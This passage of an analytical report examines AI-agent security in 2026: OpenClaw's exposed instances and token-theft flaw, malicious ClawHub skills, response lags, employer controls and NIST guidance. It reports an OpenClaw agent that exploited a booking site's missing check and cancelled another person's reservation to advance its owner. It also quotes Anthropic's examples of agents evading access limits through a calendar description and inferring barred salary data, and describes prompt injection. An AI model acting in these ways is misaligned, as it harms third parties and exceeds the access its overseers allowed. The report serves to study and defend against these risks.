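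The 63% figure changed meaning as people repeated it. By April, a participant in an online discussion, *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, was quoting a claim that 63% of more than 135,000 exposed instances had no authentication. That claim applies the percentage to a different total, and to missing authentication instead of vulnerable software. In an article published on 23 April, Çelebi (2026) described the 28,000 systems from February as compromised by hackers. The scan had found that they were exposed, which does not mean they were compromised.

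### The main flaw and the slow updates

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. If an owner opened a malicious link or website, the control page could send the owner's access token to an attacker, who could then take over the agent and run commands on the machine.

OpenClaw released the repair on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The security company depthfirst, which found the flaw, published its account on 1 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first public disclosure to an article on 3 February, but depthfirst's post is earlier. On either date, the repair was already available when the flaw became public, so owners could install it before attackers read about the flaw.

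This flaw also put installations that were kept off the public internet at risk. According to GitLab's advisory, the attack worked even on instances that accepted connections only from the same machine, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. Scans of the public internet therefore missed people who ran an old version at home.

The page titles roughly show how fast people updated. On about 9 February, 39.5% of exposed control pages still had the Clawdbot name, 38.5% had the Moltbot name, and 22% had the OpenClaw name, which was introduced at about the same time as the fix. Many of that 22% must have been new installations, so the share of existing owners who had updated was below 22%. Rao describes the 78% with older names as unpatched "weeks after" the fixes, although only ten days had passed.

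These shares are hard to reconcile with the takeover figures. If 78% of instances predated the fix, the scan should have flagged at least that many as vulnerable, but it flagged about a third. Some page titles may have come from older scan records, or the scan may have flagged only the instances whose version it could confirm. Either way, most of the exposed instances were probably out of date, and no later survey shows how many owners have since updated.

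Intruder (2026), a company that sells vulnerability scanning, said on 3 February that it had observed real exploitation, including credential theft. Its statement doesn't give a number of victims or link the thefts to this flaw.

### Whether exposure fell

Censys counted 21,639 exposed instances in January and 63,070 at the end of March, a nearly threefold rise in two months. The March search was in some ways stricter, since it covered only four ports and instances that had answered in the last day or two, while the January search covered page titles on any port. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, and credits the publicity, but it compares the March Censys count with the 135,000 on SecurityScorecard's dashboard.

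The number of exposed installations may have peaked in between and come down, but the data don't show it. Stars somewhat more than tripled over the same two months. If installations grew as fast, which is far from certain, the proportion exposed could have fallen slightly even as the number rose.

About half of the instances in March were on servers run by three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts suggests that warnings published mainly in English had not reached many of the instances' owners. It also points out that closing the port removes an instance from the count but doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do. On 31 March, attackers or researchers were still probing OpenClaw's usual port from 9,993 IP addresses, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed about a third of those addresses as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of the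 probing was aimed at OpenClaw.

### Malicious skills in ClawHub

OpenClaw users can download skills from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. A single campaign accounted for 335 of them and relied mostly on fooling the user rather than the agent. Its skills posed as useful add-ons, such as a cryptocurrency tracker, and told the user to install a supposed prerequisite that stole passwords from Macs, The Hacker News reported.

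By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count by the security firm Antiy, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An attacker could publish a skill with only a text file and an account more than a week old.

These totals probably differ partly because the skills were counted differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counted a skill republished under a new name as a separate skill. The researchers also worked from a historical copy of the marketplace and didn't have time to check everything their software had flagged.

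Nobody has established how many people installed these skills. Download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them to push their skills up the rankings.

Steinberger added a way for users to report skills on about 2 or 3 February, according to Secure Blink. By the end of May, ClawHub also checked skills automatically before publication. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), three scanners examine each skill. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products, a second scanner searches code and text for suspicious patterns, and Nvidia's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. A language model then weighs the results and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

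On 31 May, the check rated 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, about 0.3%, and 25,504 as suspicious, about 38%. These figures don't show that the malicious share fell from Koi's 12%, because Koi applied its own test to a marketplace with no such check, and Koc and colleagues say they aren't estimating how common malicious skills are. The verdicts are automated, and Koc and colleagues work for the marketplace's owner and the maker of one of the scanners.

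The most useful result is that the scanners rarely agree. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector did flag three-quarters of the suspicious ones. "Suspicious" often means that a skill asks for a lot of access, which may be legitimate. But a harmful skill written in plain English, with no infected file, would most likely be put in that group too, among 25,504 others.

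### Later flaws and the maintainers' replies

*ASTELD* reports that trackers listed more than 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's breakthrough, including nine new entries between 18 and 21 March. Eight of those nine were critical, according to *ClawSpiral*. The total partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and a project with no published advisories may just have had fewer researchers examining it.

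In April, an OpenClaw maintainer responded to a flaw that let someone with limited access gain more access. In the discussion *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, the maintainer called the practical risk "very low", especially for a personal assistant with a single user, and said the project was working with Nvidia, ByteDance, Tencent and OpenAI to strengthen the code. Another participant doubted that so many instances could lack authentication, because the installer makes that difficult.

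The defence has some support. In February, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* examined five further weaknesses listed on the company's dashboard and found none exploitable in the current version. It also lists protections the company left out, such as a rule that OpenClaw won't start on a network without a token or password. However, this defence applies to the current code, and most of the exposed instances at the time were running older versions.

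Patches also can't stop the agent from overreaching on its owner's behalf. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its owner off a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the front of the queue, then reported that its owner had moved from fourth place to third.

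Version 2.0 came out on 30 August with a redesigned interface and a faster set-up, which made OpenClaw easier to install for the people Shadow had warned away in January. The Register reviewed it and found that the sandbox was still off by default and that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys unencrypted.

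## How quickly vendors, employers and governments have responded

Vendors have fixed some flaws before they were made public but left at least one unfixed for months. Cyber agencies from five countries published joint advice on agents in May 2026, more than a year after Claude Code came out. NIST has since published definitions and principles, but not the detailed security controls for agents that it proposed in August 2025. Employers' response is harder to judge because there is little independent evidence on which safeguards they use.

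### Why a delay costs more when use is growing

Response lag is the time between a product's release or a flaw's disclosure and the fix, policy or guidance that addresses it. Doubling the lag doubles the exposure if the number of users stays the same, and more than doubles it if the number is growing.

For example, if users double every 45 days and an employer takes 180 days to write a policy, there will be 16 times as many users when the policy is ready. If nobody has stopped using the product, 15 of every 16 users will have started while the policy was being written, and they may have habits they now need to change. In general, the number of users grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L days, where D is the doubling time in days.

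If use doubles at a steady rate, those 180 days contain about 5.4 times as much unprotected use as they would with no growth. Most of that use comes near the end, so finishing the policy in 90 days would prevent 80% of it.

OpenAI's count of agent users has doubled about every 45 days for much of 2026, but that rate won't last, and the number of users at a single employer may grow much faster or slower. With a doubling time of 150 days, roughly what Codex had in late spring, the number of users would grow only 2.3-fold in 180 days. The formula also treats all users as equally exposed, although someone who connects a mailbox to an agent risks more than someone who drafts memos with it.

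### Some real lags

The table below includes three official or institutional responses. CISA (2026), the US government's cyber defence agency, announced the joint advice on 1 May. Dartmouth, an American university, advises its own users in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, including agents, through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

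| Starting point | Response | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw's main flaw made public, 1 February 2026 | Fix, 30 January | Fixed 2 days before |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills made public, about 1 February 2026 | A way for users to report skills, about 2 or 3 February | 1 or 2 days |
| File-theft weakness reported to Anthropic, 25 October 2025 | Fix in Cowork, by 30 May 2026 | Between about 80 and 217 days |
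| Cowork released, 12 January 2026 | Joint advice, 1 May | 109 days |
| Cowork released, 12 January 2026 | Dartmouth's rules, 4 August | 204 days |
| Claude Code released, February 2025 | Joint advice, 1 May 2026 | About 14 months |
| NIST's proposal for AI controls, 14 August 2025 | Draft controls for agents | None after 475 days, on 2 December 2026 |

These cases aren't a representative sample, because they include only events with known dates. Outsiders may never learn of flaws that a vendor's own staff find and quietly fix. The lags from release to guidance also depend on which product's release is used as the starting point. The agencies weren't responding to Cowork in particular, and Dartmouth may have had general rules on AI before it wrote these.

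OpenClaw's developers released a fix early, but owners had to install it themselves, and many were slow to do so. New Cowork tasks on individual plans now run on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can fix that environment for all of those users at once. I think this is a security advantage of hosted agents, though users have to send their files to the vendor to get it.

A vendor can also prepare by releasing a product slowly. In its March 2026 filing to NIST, Anthropic said it first gave Claude in Chrome to about 1,000 subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before opening it to all paying users. It moved faster with Cowork, extending access to a much cheaper plan after four days.

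Organisations can also take months to notice an incident or tell the people it affected. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites detection and notification lags of 72 days, 84 days and about four months. These are a few cases chosen for an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, so they can't show how long organisations typically take.

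### What employers can do

| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Lists the agents in use and what each can reach | Misses agents on personal accounts |
| Approved list | Allows only named agents, skills and connectors | An approved product can gain new abilities later |
| Separate accounts | Give each agent its own login with limited access | Most agents are designed to act as the user |
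| Centrally managed settings | Let an administrator fix permissions for all staff | Cover only accounts the employer manages |
| Logging | Keeps a record of what agents did | A hijacked agent's actions can look authorised |
| Ban | Forbids or blocks a product | Staff may use it elsewhere |

Lists of approved tools go out of date quickly. An employer that approved dots at launch would have found about two months later that dots could also sign in to websites with stored passwords.

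Separate accounts take more work to set up but deal with a more basic problem. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has its own login, which can read the invoice folder and draft emails but can't send them or open the rest of the mailbox. An attacker who hijacks the agent through an invoice can't make it forward company correspondence. The log also shows whether the bookkeeper or the agent deleted a file, which it wouldn't if they shared a login.

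Managed settings let a company make these choices once for everyone. According to Anthropic's August announcement, Claude Code administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. They can also block certain actions even when an employee asks for them. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and stopped maintaining lists of allowed commands by hand. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks altogether. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, but Gusto's experience suggests that staff may evade strict controls.

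Dartmouth relies mostly on its users to manage the risks. Under its rules, they should connect only the folders a task needs, watch what the agent does, browse only trusted sites and use manual approval for sensitive accounts or actions that are hard to undo. They should start with low-risk scheduled tasks, such as summaries, and check the results after each run. The university also reminds users that they are responsible for the agent's messages and purchases.

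This advice is sensible, but most of it works only while the user is paying attention, and people supervising agents miss a lot. The rule about folders is the strongest because it limits what an agent can reach for the rest of the task, even if nobody is watching. The rule about manual approval has become harder to follow on plans where Auto is now the default, because users have to remember to switch modes before they start.

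### How many employers use these controls

Good figures for each control are hard to find. McKinsey's finding that 40% of large companies were scaling agents measures adoption, not safeguards. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs adding guardrails to stop agents with too much access from causing harm. The article is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how many companies have finished adding these guardrails.

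Surveys by security vendors deserve heavy skepticism. A company that sells agent inventories benefits from finding that most employers lack one, and it may recruit respondents from its own event attendees or newsletter readers. The wording of the questions can matter even more. "Do you have full visibility of every agent?" will produce a more alarming result than "Do you keep a list of approved agents?", even though the same company could truthfully answer no to the first and yes to the second.

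Respondents can also make security look better than it is. If a company knows about 10 agents and logs all of them, it will report logging 100% of its agents. If employees are running 30 more, unlogged, on personal accounts, the true share is 25%. We therefore can't correct a vendor's survey just by discounting it for exaggeration, because exaggeration and undercounting bias the results in opposite directions.

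A better survey would randomly sample employers, ask their security teams which agents they had approved and what access each agent had, and separately ask employees which agents they used. The difference between the two sets of answers would be more informative than either set alone.

### Bans on OpenClaw and AI browsers

Within weeks, some employers and governments restricted OpenClaw or warned against using it. According to press reports from February and March 2026, a Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops, and the South Korean internet companies Kakao and Naver restricted its use at work. Chinese authorities warned state agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, against installing it on office computers.

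An employer can announce a ban on OpenClaw in a day, and there was good reason to hurry because most exposed installations were out of date and hundreds of malicious skills were in circulation. But a ban on office computers doesn't stop an employee from running OpenClaw on a rented server and connecting a work mailbox to it. The employer can prevent this only by controlling which outside programs may connect to its mail.

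Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, told security chiefs in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the time being. It said that the default settings put convenience ahead of security and that the browsers could send page contents and open tabs to the vendor's servers. The advice came about five months after Perplexity released Comet and less than two months after OpenAI released Atlas.

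Employers can easily block a browser agent when it is a separate program. But by August 2026, OpenAI had replaced its Atlas browser with a Chrome extension, so a company that had blocked Atlas by name could now have a browser agent inside the browser it requires everyone to use. Employers would also have to control extensions and keep checking for agents added by updates to approved software.

### Defaults for large organisations

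OpenAI and Anthropic have set different defaults for enterprise customers. Mediasat reports that dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, at no extra charge until 13 January 2027. Anthropic still had auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers in late October, although in August it had planned to change this for Claude Code within about a month.

OpenAI's default controls whether an always-on agent is available to employees at all, while Anthropic's controls how often an agent they already use must ask for approval. OpenAI's choice doesn't prove that it is less careful overall, because the two defaults control different things and OpenAI has stricter safeguards for some actions, such as payments.

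Still, I think an always-on agent should stay off until an administrator turns it on. During the introductory period nobody has to approve a bill, and companies often rely on that approval as a check without intending to. An administrator who ignores the announcement in effect decides about access to email and calendars without considering it. The risk depends on what employees connect, so a company that already restricts connections to outside apps may be little affected.

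OpenAI could fairly argue for making dots available to employers, since employees who want one can otherwise buy it on a personal plan for $20 a month, outside any company log. But that isn't a reason to have dots on before anyone at the company has looked at the settings.

### Advice from national cyber agencies

CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), a secondary summary, the agencies told organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, another secondary account, quotes a passage that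 puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

If employers followed this advice literally, they couldn't use agents for much of what vendors advertise, because company mailboxes and invoice folders almost always contain sensitive information. Dartmouth is more permissive and lets agents work with sensitive accounts if the user manually approves the actions.

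The principle of reversibility is easier to apply to a product that people already use. An employer could let an agent draft emails but not send them, or edit copies of files but not the originals. Employers can take these measures without predicting how the agent might go wrong, but the measures don't prevent leaks, which can't be reversed.

Codex already had more than 4 million weekly users when the agencies published, so they were late for early adopters. The timing was better for office workers because ChatGPT Work didn't come out until July.

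### The US request for information

On 8 January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking the public how to secure AI agents, with comments due by 9 March (docket NIST-2025-0035).

In its response, Anthropic argued that NIST's existing documents have no category for an agent that causes harm while working normally. Those documents deal mainly with outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one. In NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, all seven examples begin with "an attacker".

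Anthropic gave three examples of what this leaves out:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user wanted only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

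In each case, the agent uses only access it has been given, so a monitor that looks for stolen passwords or unusual logins would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic wanted NIST to develop shared terms and ways to measure security. It opposed detailed technical mandates, arguing that the technology changes too fast, though it also has an obvious interest in avoiding them. Its point about measurement is sound, because a bank that wants to know how well two agents resist prompt injection has no standard test to consult. In its explainer on trustworthy agents, Anthropic likewise notes that companies test their own systems by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

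In the filing, Anthropic also cites the Model Context Protocol, its open standard for connecting models to tools, as proof that industry can set standards faster than formal bodies. Companies adopted the protocol within months. But Anthropic admits elsewhere in the filing that security norms for these tools are underdeveloped, because developers currently have more reason to ship quickly and connect to as much as possible. The protocol's rapid adoption isn't evidence that industry will be as quick to secure the connections.

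NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on its request for information, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Industry groups also asked for reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, came out on 18 May, 70 days after comments closed. It reports wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

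### What NIST has published since

The first practical document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), came on 16 October, 281 days after the request. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting an agent's access to checking that containment works before restarting it. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they "may also apply to deployers". The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to do so.

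The new term "SI control incident" fills part of the gap that Anthropic described. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that break limits its operator set, including implicit ones. The case of the agent that worked out salaries would probably qualify. The email deletion is harder to classify, because the user told the agent to delete emails and it misunderstood which ones.

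National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that prompt injection is not a control incident, because an agent following an attacker's instructions still counts as instructed. Suppose an agent sends customer records to an outside address. If a planted email told it to, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the agent decided on its own that this was the quickest way to finish a report, it is a control incident. An employer that has just found the transfer may not know which it was, so it needs a plan that covers both.

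This came more than five months after the joint advice of 1 May, so National Law Review is wrong, at least about deployers, to call it the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

Parnes objects that the official guidance neglects the outsiders an agent harms. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but this helps only if the organisation running the agent notices the harm and knows who suffered it. Otherwise, a company whose records were taken may have to discover the theft on its own.

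On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

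These principles apply directly to the mailbox problem. A hijacked agent acting under its owner's login is a good example of what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate access. However, today's office agents mostly act under their owner's login, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It still plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practice guide.

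Other work is further from completion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), published in draft on 9 November, updates NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. NIST also plans to revise its incident guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, which would answer Anthropic's criticism more fully. NIST has also proposed separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but had not posted a draft of either by early December.

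OpenAI's count of agent users grew to more than 35 million between NIST's request in January and its first practices in October. Most of those users will never read a NIST document, so it matters more to them whether vendors and employers do. The work that vendors and employers could apply most directly is the least finished.

### Whether practice is really behind

Anthropic, which has a reason to deny that practice lags, told NIST in March that basic care over passwords and permissions in agent tools "lags behind what is standard elsewhere". It was describing the wider market for tools, and it considers the lag normal for a new technology. It points out that people took years to learn not to put credit card numbers in emails, and says the challenge is to learn the equivalent lessons faster this time. The example of OpenClaw suggests that this isn't happening everywhere, since version 2.0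 still left the sandbox off by default seven months after OpenClaw's first security crisis.

Improved defaults are a serious argument against the claim, because they protect people who never read any guidance. Cowork ran code in a sandbox from its first day, and auto mode now checks actions that many people used to approve without reading. If vendors' defaults provide most of the protection, NIST's slowness matters less. But defaults can also become less protective, as dots in ChatGPT Enterprise show, and users have no independent standard for judging them.

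Quick repairs are real, though they depend on someone recognising the problem, which Anthropic at first failed to do with Rehberger's report.

Few large losses have been confirmed. In March, Anthropic called the threats "largely theoretical" and said that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware. That was a little too reassuring, because researchers had already found hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, although most of these tricked people rather than agents. Anthropic expects attackers to target agents more as agents gain access to more valuable things. The low number of confirmed large losses in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when far more people use agents.

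Published evidence also overrepresents failures. If a security company tests 50 agents and finds a serious flaw in five, it may publish five alarming posts and nothing about the other 45. News outlets then repeat the largest number, as they did with OpenClaw's exposed instances. Vendors have the opposite bias because they choose which of their own tests to publish, but the two biases don't exactly cancel out.

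The strongest evidence against a general lag may be that some organisations are waiting to adopt agents. The commenters whom Riggs and colleagues summarised widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. Many of them sell agents or security, so they may overstate this, but the claim is plausible for banks and hospitals, which often need to show a regulator how they assessed a risk. An organisation that postpones agents until it can assess them is adopting them slowly rather than securing them poorly. However, slow guidance holds back these cautious employers most, while an employee with a personal subscription can connect an agent to a work mailbox in an afternoon.
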